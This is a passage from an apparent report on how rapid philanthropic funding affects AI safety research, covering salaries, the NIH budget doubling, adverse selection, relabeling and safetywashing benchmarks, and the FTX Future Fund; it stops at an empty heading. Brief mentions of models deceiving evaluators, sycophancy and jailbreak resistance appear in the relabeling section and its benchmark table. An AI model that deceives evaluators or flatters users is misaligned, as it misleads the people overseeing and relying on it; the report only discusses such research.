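| 1 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| 2 | × 2.1 | × 1.4 |

Any estimate of how many more people higher pay would bring into AI safety is a guess, and the answer probably differs a lot between jobs. The field is tiny compared with the software industry, so a modest pay rise could attract many engineers. It might attract few research supervisors, because hardly anyone outside the field has the experience. An organisation that raises pay can also hire from other AI safety organisations, so its director may conclude that higher pay works even if the field as a whole gains nobody.

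### Government money and scientists' pay

The classic evidence comes from US government spending on research and development (R&D). Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most R&D spending is salaries. Using data from a large household survey, he found that government R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on his paper, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rises. A general boom in engineering is therefore less likely to explain the result.

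Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, between a quarter and a third of the estimated effect reflected higher pay. He also found that government funding raised costs for firms that received none of it. A computer manufacturer, for example, had to pay its electrical engineers more because government projects were competing for them.

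Supporters of public research funding dispute that it displaces private research. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites Cockburn and Henderson, who reviewed more than 60 articles and knew of no systematic quantitative study that found a negative impact of public science. It also cites a World Bank working paper that found that government funding significantly increases R&D investment. But investment measured in dollars includes any rise in salaries, so this finding is compatible with Goolsbee's. Research funding can still be worthwhile if higher pay accounts for a third of its apparent effect.

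### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2008) puts the increase at 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research. The NIH made its grants larger and awarded more of them. Researchers also submitted more proposals, so the share that won funding stayed at roughly 25%.

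Universities and medical centres expanded. *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2024) reports that they hired many young researchers on "soft money", salaries that last only as long as a grant. The number of postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate, rose rapidly. But Freeman and Van Reenen report that biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing steadily, as they had before, and that the biological and medical sciences did not increase their share of US scientific articles.

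The growth stopped in 2003. By 2007, the NIH budget was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer price inflation, and 10.9% below it after adjusting for biomedical research costs, which had kept rising faster than consumer prices. From 2003 to 2006, the NIH protected the real value of its grants and cut the number of new awards by 20%. Researchers responded by submitting more proposals, because each one was less likely to be funded and a failed renewal could close a laboratory. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. The NIH also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9%.

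Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with the accelerator model of investment, in which firms buy new equipment when demand grows and stop when it levels off, even at a high level. In research, new hires take the place of equipment. The same applies to AI safety: if growth at dedicated organisations slowed from 25% a year to 5%, they would create about 70 jobs a year instead of 350. Openings for newcomers would fall by four fifths, even though nobody had lost a job.

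The older scientists who had wanted the doubling also came to regret its effects. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) blamed an "erroneous assumption of never-ending rapid growth" for a system so competitive that it discouraged outstanding students and kept experienced researchers from their best work. Two of the four authors, Marc Kirschner and Harold Varmus, had argued in *Science* in 1993 for a doubling, and Varmus later ran the NIH while its budget grew.

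Sampat calls the results "mixed, at best", but nobody knows what US biomedicine would have produced without the extra money. Publication counts are also a poor measure of medical progress, and Sampat notes that most important drugs have some link to NIH research. The evidence is stronger on the speed of the increase than on its size. If the extra cost of expanding rises with the square of each year's increase, spreading an expansion evenly over five years cuts that extra cost to a fifth of what it would be in one year. The NIH took five years to double its budget, whereas philanthropic funding for AI safety more than tripled in 2026 alone.

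Foundations that fund AI safety can save money, unlike the NIH, which works with annual budgets and was under pressure to spend the money quickly. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a payment to each grant for a reserve that supports researchers when funding levels off. An extra 10% on a three-year grant would keep a group going for three to four months, enough time to look for another funder but not to finish a long project.

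### What people in AI safety earn

METR has advertised research jobs for several years, most recently in *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* and *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026). The table compares METR's pay with pay for similar jobs at AI companies. The company figures come from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and its London version, and from OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026). The grantmaker figures come from Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* and the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

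| Employer and job | Date of notice | Yearly pay before equity and bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research engineer | May 2024 or earlier | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, researcher | December 2025 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, researcher | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher, San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher, London | February 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 |
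| OpenAI, misalignment researcher | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight researcher | May 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, safety grantmaker | undated | $220,000–$300,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, grantmakers at four levels | May 2026 | $151,800–$319,500 |

METR was open to offering exceptional researchers salaries "much higher" than its range, and in December it offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. MATS fellows receive a stipend equivalent to about $83,000 a year, less than a fifth of the top of METR's range.

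Tax filings record what an employer paid, rather than what it was prepared to offer in a job notice. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's filings, lists 11 paid staff for 2024. Including pay from related organisations, their median pay was about $236,000, and nine received less than $250,000, the bottom of METR's current pay range. Some may have worked for only part of the year. Salaries made up half of METR's expenses, so a 50% pay rise would have increased its total costs by about a quarter.

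*Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) collects such filings for many AI safety and effective altruist organisations. The most common pay in 2023 was around $178,000, but the filings mainly name senior and highly paid staff. Pay varied a lot even within this group. MATS, which Kidd co-directs, paid its two directors $123,879 and $112,551, according to a filing on the data site Siviq, though these amounts may cover less than a full year.

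### Whether donations are raising pay

Kidd found that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR AI, paid different salaries for equivalent roles, and guessed that differences in funding were the main reason. If that guess is right, a surge of donations would raise pay at the organisations that receive them. Higher pay could then spread to other organisations, because employers compare salaries. Kidd, for example, had gathered these figures for a review of MATS's own salaries.

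But AI companies probably influence technical pay more than donors do. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Anthropic alone has more than 2,500 employees, probably well above the total at dedicated safety organisations, and was offering staff software engineers $320,000 to $405,000 in August (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). AI companies also offer equity, which can be worth more than the salary. METR's top salary is within 10% of Anthropic's, so most of the remaining pay gap is equity, which a non-profit cannot offer.

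Pay at Coefficient Giving is a better test of how donations affect salaries, since AI companies hire few grantmakers. In a job notice from August 2025 or earlier, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, offered senior program associates $186,861. In May 2026, it offered $151,800 to $189,000 for the same rank, depending on team and location. Pay at this rank had not clearly risen, although the funder's budget for AI work was growing fast. It offered program officers $193,999 in March 2026 and $225,000 to $280,000 in May, but the earlier job may have been a different kind of work.

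METR's figures are also ambiguous. The bottom of its salary range rose by 39% between the 2024 notice and December 2025, while the top rose by only 7%. Either higher pay for the same people or a decision to stop hiring the least experienced candidates could explain this. The range did not change between December and March, though few of the grants from this year's expansion could have affected it by then.

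Cause and effect are especially hard to separate when the money comes from AI labs. When Anthropic's share price rises, its employees can donate more, and they also have more to lose by leaving for a non-profit. Donations and non-profit salaries could therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. Once employees can sell their shares, the effect on salaries may reverse, because someone who has just become rich can afford to take a job at METR for half the pay.

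### The case for paying more

The strongest reason to raise pay is that experienced people are worth much more to the field than they cost. In the earlier model of money and people, one more experienced person is worth as much as extra funding equal to about seven salaries. The pay rise in the opening example costs 3.7 times the old salary per additional researcher, so it is worthwhile even though most of the money goes to people who already had jobs.

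For a small pay rise, each additional person costs 1 + 1/ε salaries, where ε is the elasticity of labour supply. This exceeds seven salaries only if ε is below about 0.17. The calculation assumes that newcomers are as good as existing staff and would not otherwise be doing safety work. If METR hires an alignment researcher from Anthropic, the field gains only the difference between what that person achieves in the two jobs.

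Higher pay can also keep mentors and other experienced people who would otherwise leave, and it widens access to the field. A low salary in Berkeley or London is easiest to accept for someone with savings, wealthy parents and no children, and it excludes many of the mid-career managers the field lacks.

Charities can pay generous salaries without spending lavishly on other things. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes the blogger Ozy, who has long wanted effective altruist charities to pay well above the non-profit average but also wants them to get as much as possible from every dollar.

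### What higher pay can damage

A general rise in salaries would hurt organisations without rich donors most. Like the computer manufacturers in Goolsbee's account, they would have to match salaries that someone else's money had pushed up. METR, which refuses money from AI companies and their executives, could have to pay higher wages because of lab-derived money without receiving any. Campaign groups that Anthropic's employees are unlikely to support would have the same problem and fewer alternative funders.

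Salaries are also hard to reduce later. A group with two years of salaries in reserve has 16 months' worth after a 50% pay rise. If its income then falls, it has to either cut pay and lose the staff with the best alternatives, or cut jobs, usually those of the newest people. Transformer notes that non-profits that had counted on grants promised by FTX's foundation were badly hurt when it collapsed. Bonuses and signing payments are easier to stop than salaries, so they suit a donor who cannot promise the money for long.

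The effect on culture is harder to measure. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (2026) argues that universities and mission-driven laboratories should support researchers at every level rather than compete with technology companies on pay. That advice is easier to follow in physics than in AI safety, where companies hire for nearly the same work. But it is a fair warning against spending a surge of new money on a few star researchers while fellows live on stipends.

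*Reflections on Anthropic and EA* supports paying more than the minimum but says standards seem to be slipping as Anthropic's money approaches, as they did when FTX was spending freely. One essay in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* says money becomes abstract to someone earning $500,000 a year, and another complains that AI safety meetups have become fancier and more expensive. These are impressions from a few people inside the movement, mostly in or around San Francisco. Anthropic seems to share the general worry about money's influence. It reportedly tests whether job candidates came for the money by asking how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

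### Telling a higher price from better staff

Rising salaries are a loss to donors if the same people do the same work for more money, but may be a gain if the money attracts better people. Larger grants are just as ambiguous. Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant grew by roughly 40% between 2022 and 2025. A group whose grant grows from $2 million to $3 million might pay its ten people $300,000 each instead of $200,000, hire five more people at the old salary, or keep the same staff and salaries and spend $1 million on computing power.

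Funders could separate these cases by recording how many years of staff time each grant pays for, and at what level of experience. They already receive grantees' budgets, so this would take little extra work. If the cost of a year of work by a researcher with five years' experience rose by 30% while company salaries rose by 10%, donations would probably have caused much of the difference.

Researchers could make a cruder check without the funders' help by using tax filings, which list senior staff and their pay each year. They could compare the raises of people who stayed in the same job with the pay of new hires who replaced someone. Large raises for those who stayed would suggest that organisations were paying more for the same work, while much higher pay for replacements alone would suggest that they were hiring more senior people. Because filings take a long time to appear, they will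 not show the effects of the 2026 expansion until at least late 2027.

Pay and experience don't measure ability. To measure it, an employer could keep old work tests and have graders mark them alongside new ones without knowing the year of each. If METR offered 40% more than before and the candidates who accepted scored no better, it would be paying more for the same quality. It should also ask new staff where they would have worked otherwise, since hiring someone with a better score adds little to the field if that person would have joined another safety team.

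## Adverse selection and relabeling

Larger grants and higher pay change who applies to the field and how applicants describe their work. Adverse selection occurs when an offer most strongly attracts the people a funder would least want, which makes the applicant pool worse. For example, bigger budgets might bring in hundreds of applicants who would lose interest as soon as the money stopped. Relabeling means describing work that people would have done anyway in the terms of a newly funded field. A machine-learning researcher who has spent years making image classifiers more accurate, for instance, might win a safety grant for the same experiments by calling them robustness research.

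Adverse selection and relabeling can both happen without anyone lying, unlike fraud, in which a researcher invents results or spends the grant on something else. A researcher who sincerely but wrongly believes that more accurate classifiers will make AI safe has made an honest error. A researcher who drops classifiers to study how models deceive their evaluators has joined the field, even if money was the only reason. To tell relabeling from real conversion, a funder has to ask what the researcher would have worked on without the grant.

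### The argument for adverse selection

The argument has three premises: larger and easier grants attract more applicants, the newcomers care less on average about reducing risks from AI, and funders can't easily tell them from the people who care more. If all three hold, the average grant gets worse as budgets grow.

Money attracts some applicants much more than others. The NIH sometimes reserves money for a topic it has chosen and issues a "request for applications". *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these requests to measure how readily scientists change direction. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists were more likely to apply when more money was on offer, but the topic's closeness to their past work mattered far more. Being in the top 1% for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

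New applicants to a safety fund are therefore likely to come mostly from neighbouring fields. The nearest is machine learning in general, which is so much larger than AI safety that even slight interest from its researchers would greatly change the mix of applicants. If 1% of 100,000 machine-learning researchers applied, the fund would receive 1,000 proposals.

People who join only when pay rises can be as committed as those who joined earlier, because low pay also keeps out committed people with good alternatives. Suppose Ana could earn $200,000 elsewhere and would give up $100,000 of it to work on safety. Ben could earn the same but would give up only $20,000. Carla could earn $280,000 and would give up $100,000. A field that pays $100,000 gets only Ana. At $180,000 it gets all three. Ben cares less than Ana, but Carla cares just as much, and her better outside offer suggests she may be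 more able.

In biomedicine, Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. But many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

This matters more when a grant pays for open-ended research than when it pays for something the funder can check on delivery, such as a dataset. Ben's dataset may be as good as Ana's. But in two years of open-ended research, he will make many choices that no funder sees, such as dropping an important question because another one will produce a paper sooner.

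### What a weak screen does to a weak pool

Whether funders can tell good applications from poor ones depends on the accuracy of their screening and on the base rate, the share of good applications in the pool. Suppose a screen passes 80% of good applications and 20% of poor ones. If p is the base rate, the share of good applications among those that pass is

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

If half the applications are good, 80% of those that pass the screen will be good. If a tenth are good, that share falls to about 31%, even though the screen is equally accurate. The table shows a hypothetical surge that doubles the good applications and multiplies the poor ones by 18.

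| | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Good applications | 50 | 100 |
| Poor applications | 50 | 900 |
| Good applications that pass | 40 | 80 |
| Poor applications that pass | 10 | 180 |
| Share of good grants | 80% | 31% |

The surge has not driven any good applicants away. If each grant costs $1 million and the funder pays for everything that passes, it spends another $210 million and gets 40 more good projects. That is $5.25 million per additional good project, compared with $1.25 million per good project before the surge. A funder that can afford only 50 grants will now fund about 15 good projects instead of 40.

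To get back to 80% good grants without losing more good applicants, the funder would need a screen that passes only about 2% of poor applications. That would be hard for any test to achieve, and motive is especially hard to test. Anthropic reportedly tries to test it by asking candidates about its stock falling to zero. Fore quotes a candidate who answered honestly that they would not be happy. A committed person could easily say the same, and someone who came for the money could prepare a nobler answer. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get hired.

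Past sacrifices are harder to fake than interview answers. Someone who left a job that paid twice as much to work on safety probably cares about it. But a funder who looks for such sacrifices will favour people who could afford a pay cut.

### Why relabeling is easy in AI safety

No agreed boundary separates AI safety from ordinary AI research. A more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes but can do more damage in the wrong hands. A model that follows instructions better may be safer and is also a better product. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to locate the boundary by measurement in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

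They took the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with higher benchmark scores always meaning greater safety:

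| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31% |
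| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they tested were closely tied to capability. A developer can raise scores on these by training a larger model, so a proposal to improve TruthfulQA scores may describe ordinary AI development. They suggested three causes of safetywashing: the wish to appeal to grantmakers, public relations, and a habit of counting whatever safety teams publish as safety research. But they studied benchmarks, not grants, so their results are good evidence that relabeling would be easy and little evidence of how common it is.

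A high correlation weakens the case for a grant, because companies will improve the property anyway as they build better products. The property can still be important, since people need truthful answers, for example, whether these come from safety research or from larger models.

The figures describe models such as Llama 3 that developers have long since replaced, and correlations change over time. ANLI, a language test designed to fool the best models of its day, may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 82%. A project that deserved a safety grant a few years ago may therefore be routine product development today. A funder who wants to use the method has to repeat it on current models.

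### Evidence from other funded fields

Nanotechnology is a well-known case of a label that attracted money. The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress had provided about $21.8 billion by fiscal year 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. *nano a gigantic label* (2003) reports that Eric Drexler, who popularised the term, complained that scientists were relabeling work they had been doing for decades. Drexler had founded a nanotechnology think tank and had his own idea of what the word should mean, so his complaint is weak evidence by itself.

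A count of companies supports him. In *Hedging your bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley cite Woolley's earlier study of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories. Only 298 of them, or 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities. A directory entry is much easier to get than a grant, and some publishers may have listed firms without asking them, so we can't infer that 82% of public grants went to relabeled work.

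Granqvist and colleagues found that capabilities alone did not explain which executives used the nanotechnology label. Some firms claimed the label without having the technology, while others had the technology but avoided the label, partly for fear that they couldn't deliver what people would expect from it. If relabeling gave AI safety a bad name, some of its best researchers might stop using the term too. The OECD warns of a similar effect in innovation policy, where governments call ordinary programmes "missions" and may erode the credibility of the real ones.

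Changing the work is much harder than changing its description. Myers estimates that a scientist would need about four times the expected funding to accept a shift in topic of one standard deviation. That shift is smaller than it sounds. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. An earlier version of the paper said scientists would need an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Rewriting a proposal in the language of a new field takes a few days. Unless a funder looks closely at the planned experiments, a modest grant is therefore more likely to change how scientists describe their work than what they work on.

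Machine-learning researchers are probably cheaper to redirect than biologists. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas machine-learning researchers can use the same computers to study accuracy or deception. NIH staff also told Myers that they use requests for applications to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which suggests that scientists already found many of those topics unattractive.

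A Swedish study casts doubt on whether receiving a targeted grant changes what researchers work on. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared researchers who applied to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with similar researchers who did not. Applicants moved closer to the call's topic than non-applicants, but rejected applicants moved about as much as winners. The applicants may have been moving toward the topic already, or writing the application may have given them new plans, in which case the call influenced even people it didn't fund. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is right.

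### Why a funder might accept both

Relabeled work can still be useful, and a grant may allow a team to do more of it or finish it sooner. The researchers may also come to take the label seriously as they attend the field's workshops and hire students who care about its problems. Rip and Voß's *Umbrella Terms* describes how nanotechnology became an established field under that name despite its vague beginnings, while sustainability research did so only partly because several labels competed. This is a reasonable defence of some relabeling, but a funder should still count only what the grant adds. If a company would have paid for the same experiments, a safety grant mainly saves the company money.

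Outsiders can also bring skills that the field lacks, though the evidence on people who change fields is mixed. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral students who switched discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that during the rise of deep learning, machine-learning researchers who stuck rigidly to their old topics kept publishing but tended to produce less influential work. The setting of the second study is closer to AI safety, where the systems being studied change every few months. Doctoral students also have less to bring from their old discipline than a cryptographer with 15 years of experience.

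If funders tried to protect themselves by supporting only people who share their beliefs, they would exclude critics whose work the field needs. *Safetywashing* came mostly from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, yet it concluded that alignment theory was a counterproductive guide to research. A funder who insisted on faith in alignment theory would have turned down a useful check on the field's own benchmarks. Selecting for beliefs also fails to keep opportunists out, because anyone can learn the expected opinions in a few weeks of reading, and honest sceptics are the least willing to pretend.

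### What better screening costs

A funder can test people's work instead of their beliefs. In the hypothetical surge above, 80 good and 180 poor applications passed the first screen. Suppose the funder then gives each of these applicants a $2,000 paid work test. Like the first screen, the test passes 80% of good applicants and 20% of poor ones, and its errors are independent of the first screen's. Alternatively, the funder could give each applicant $200,000 up front and the other $800,000 only if they reach a milestone. Real work should be better evidence of quality than a test, so the table uses assumed pass rates of 90% for good projects and 10% for poor ones at the milestone.

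| Method | Good projects funded in full | Poor projects funded in full | Total cost | Cost per good project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen only | 80 | 180 | $260 million | $3.3 million |
| Work test | 64 | 36 | $101 million | $1.6 million |
| Milestone | 72 | 18 | $124 million | $1.7 million |

Both methods halve the cost per good project. The work test is cheaper but loses 16 good projects, twice as many as the milestone. It also takes staff time. If each test needs a day to set and mark, 260 tests would occupy a grantmaker for more than a year. That is a serious drawback when grantmakers are scarce, though funders could pay outside researchers to do the marking. Milestones suit projects whose early results show whether they are working. A theorist with nothing to show after six months may be wasting time or may be close to a proof, and a strict deadline would push theorists towards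 problems likely to yield quick results.

Short concept notes let funders reject weak proposals early and with less work. The think tank IFP recommends them to US science agencies because programme staff can give feedback on an idea before anyone writes a full application. However, a form that takes an hour will also attract people who would never have spent a month on a proposal, so notes save time on each application but probably increase the number of applications. IFP also favours "golden tickets", which let one reviewer advance a project that the others dislike. These could protect critics and unusual outsiders from a panel whose members agree too much.

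References from established researchers are quick to check and clearly influence who is selected. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that having a referee who published in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage switchers faced in admissions. But a funder who relies on references will miss capable people whom nobody in the field knows yet.

Audits work better against fraud than against relabeling, because a relabeled project's accounts can be in order. Audits also need heavy penalties to deter people. If a funder audits one grant in ten, someone who cares only about money will still take the risk unless the penalty is more than nine times the gain.

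A better way to check for relabeling is to compare the proposal with the applicant's earlier work. Myers measured this kind of similarity with software that compares texts and gives more weight to rare topics. A safety fund could do the same for almost no money. If a proposal closely resembles the applicant's earlier papers, and none of those papers mentions safety, a grantmaker should ask what will change. The applicant may have a good answer, since some ordinary research was already relevant to safety.

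If funders published their reasons for each grant, outside experts could point out work that a company or university was already doing. But publishing the reasons takes staff time, and future applicants would learn from them which words to use. Funders can limit that effect by also publishing what they expected a project to achieve and, a year or two later, what it achieved, because applicants can copy wording more easily than results.

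When funders pay for results, for instance through prizes, recipients' motives hardly matter. But funders have to specify the result in advance, and a badly chosen measure would directly reward relabeling. A prize for the highest TruthfulQA score in 2024 would probably have gone to the developer of one of the most capable models, whether or not that developer had done any safety research.

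## The FTX Future Fund as a test of rapid spending

The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of AI safety, biosecurity, economic growth and several other causes, opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November with its parent company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It had no connection with the similarly named Long-Term Future Fund. Its first four months are evidence of how fast a small team can give money away, and its collapse shows what happens to a field when a large funder stops giving.

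Most of the Future Fund's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and three of his colleagues also made major contributions. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said they would give at least $100 million that year and could in principle give $1 billion. The team had four people and no specialist in any of the causes. One reader asked what the fund would add, since Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than projects to fund. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, replied that new methods of giving might lead to projects that would not otherwise exist. The team planned to try an open call for applications, regranting (giving other people budgets from which to make grants), prizes, and recruiting founders.

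### The first $132 million

By the end of June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its *Future Fund June 2022 Update*:

| Method | Grants | Total | Average | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million |

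The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. The team decided on most within about two weeks, as promised, but 12% took longer. The call took about twice as much time as the team had hoped. Staff could quickly reject most applications because they had little to do with the fund's aims, but debating borderline cases took up much of the staff's time. They thought an hour spent on their other activities produced more than twice as much value as an hour spent on the call, and they planned no second call for the next few months.

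The call also failed to attract many new founders. The team had hoped that technology entrepreneurs would propose projects, but most of the interesting applications came from people already working on these causes or involved in effective altruism. A longer call might have done better, since, as one commenter objected, three weeks is too short for someone with a full-time job to work out a plan. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, whereas the fund wanted projects that started small and could grow once they had shown results. Many other applications seemed "shoehorned" into the fund's areas of interest, perhaps because applicants were relabeling their work.

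Regranting went better. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* introduced 21 regrantors, and by April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to pay for him to work on biosecurity. Staff approved the grant in less than a day, which let Leach accept before a law firm's offer expired. Most of the projects that regrantors found were new to the team, and it spent less than half as much staff time per dollar as on the open call. But by June, more than half the regrantors had made no grants, and the programme had used less than a third of the $100 million or more set aside for it.

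Prizes and founder recruitment had barely begun. The fund had paid for a few prizes that others ran, including $900,000 for blog writing, but it was still drafting its own large prizes. It was also planning its own start-up.

More than half the money went to 25 grants that staff chose themselves. The two largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Together they made up over a fifth of the fund's giving. Fortune (2022) reported that Beckstead and William MacAskill, another member of the team, were advisers to Longview. These may have been good grants, but giving $29 million to organisations a funder already knows takes little time. One reader of the launch announcement had warned that a small team judging proposals quickly would favour well-known applicants. Longview also still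 had to find recipients for its $15 million, so that money had only moved from one grantmaker to another.

A small team can therefore commit money fast. The fund's five staff placed about $26 million per person in four months, an annual rate of roughly $80 million. That is more than the $30 million to $60 million that each AI safety grantmaker would have to place in 2026, though the team had help from the regrantors and outside advisers. It did this mostly through large grants, with the 41 grants of at least $500,000 accounting for 83% of the money.

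The fund spent slowly relative to its donors' wealth. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) guessed that it would give $300 million that year, about 1% of the $30 billion that Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang were thought to own. According to Rob Reich, newly rich people have usually given at the same low rate.

### Whether standards fell

The Future Fund is a better test of fast grantmaking than of how much money AI safety can absorb. In its first four months, it made 76 AI grants worth $20 million, or 15% of its total. At that pace, it would have given AI $60 million a year. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $74 million to AI safety in 2022, so this would have been an increase of about 80%. In the production function used earlier, that would cut the value of the last dollar by a third if the number of experienced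 people stayed the same. Philanthropic funding for AI safety more than tripled in 2026, a much larger increase.

Nobody outside the fund can say exactly how high its standards were. The team estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving much weight to the regrantor's opinion. It might have refused the other 20%, about $6 million, on its own judgment. Some of those grants could have been the best ones, since the purpose of regranting was to find projects that the team would overlook. The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.9 after FTX collapsed, which is firmer evidence that standards were lower across the field while FTX's money lasted.

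The team planned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants and to review the regranting programme after October. It resigned in November, and nobody appears to have published a systematic assessment since. Some recipients have lasted. SecureBio, for instance, received $1.2 million to hire key staff and was running a detection project in 2025. But examples like this don't show how many grants failed or what the surviving recipients would have done without the money.

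Readers of the June update suggested better ways to evaluate the grants, such as comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. The fund had also partly randomised whether people became regrantors with their own budgets or could only recommend grants, so a researcher could compare the grants from each group. The collapse made these comparisons harder because some winners never received all their money. But it also made a new comparison possible, between grantees who were paid before November and similar grantees who were not, which a researcher with the fund's records could still attempt.

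### The argument over free spending

People in effective altruism began to worry about the new money months before it disappeared. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, Young (2022) recalled living on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal to consider applying for a salary five times as large. Other critics pointed to student groups that offered free restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid retreats. They feared that outsiders would see this spending as self-serving, and that free travel would lead students to stop questioning the groups' ideas.

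The fund's own grants give some support to the claim that spending on events and students rose. Besides the money for the Centre for Effective Altruism, it gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships to talented high-school students. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes a complaint that these scholarships were worth $50,000, were unconditional, and that people had set up online groups to game grant applications. This is hearsay, but it is the kind of behaviour we would expect from adverse selection. The evidence on pay is weaker. Young compares a frugal graduate's budget with a professional wage, which doesn't show that pay for the same job had risen.

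MacAskill's essay, published in May, was partly a reply to such worries. He accepted that extravagance could repel committed people, that people might come to believe whatever helped them get funding, and that easy money could keep mediocre projects going. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. He argued that critics attack organisations that make mistakes, while hardly anyone gets blamed for not founding an organisation that was needed. He also thought frugality had kept out capable people who were unwilling to live on very little. MacAskill worked for the fund, so he was defending his own project, but he described most of the risks fairly.

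One of his arguments for faster spending was that small grants are a good way to find large opportunities. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one reveals a project that could use $100 million at 1.2 times the value of the funder's last dollar. Moving $100 million to that project does as much extra good as $20 million of ordinary grants, and the tests cost $10 million. But if the chance that the $100 million is still available when the tests end is below 50%, and no other funder would take over the project, the tests cost more than their expected return. The Future Fund paid for many such tests but shut down before it could expand the successful projects.

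MacAskill also argued that building the movement had been an excellent investment, because about $200 million in spending had attracted more than $30 billion in potential funding, a ratio of 150 to 1. Nearly all of that $30 billion was the apparent wealth of FTX's founders. He thought the ratio would still be well above 10 to 1 for someone who doubted that a success like FTX's could happen again, but he did not show the calculation.

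He warned that funding could fall sharply, "especially if FTX crashes", but he still wanted the movement to prepare mainly for more money, because it could do more good if its funding grew. That advice is reasonable for a donor choosing between strategies but dangerous for a small organisation, which may have to close if it expands in expectation of more money and funding then crashes.

### What the collapse did to grantees

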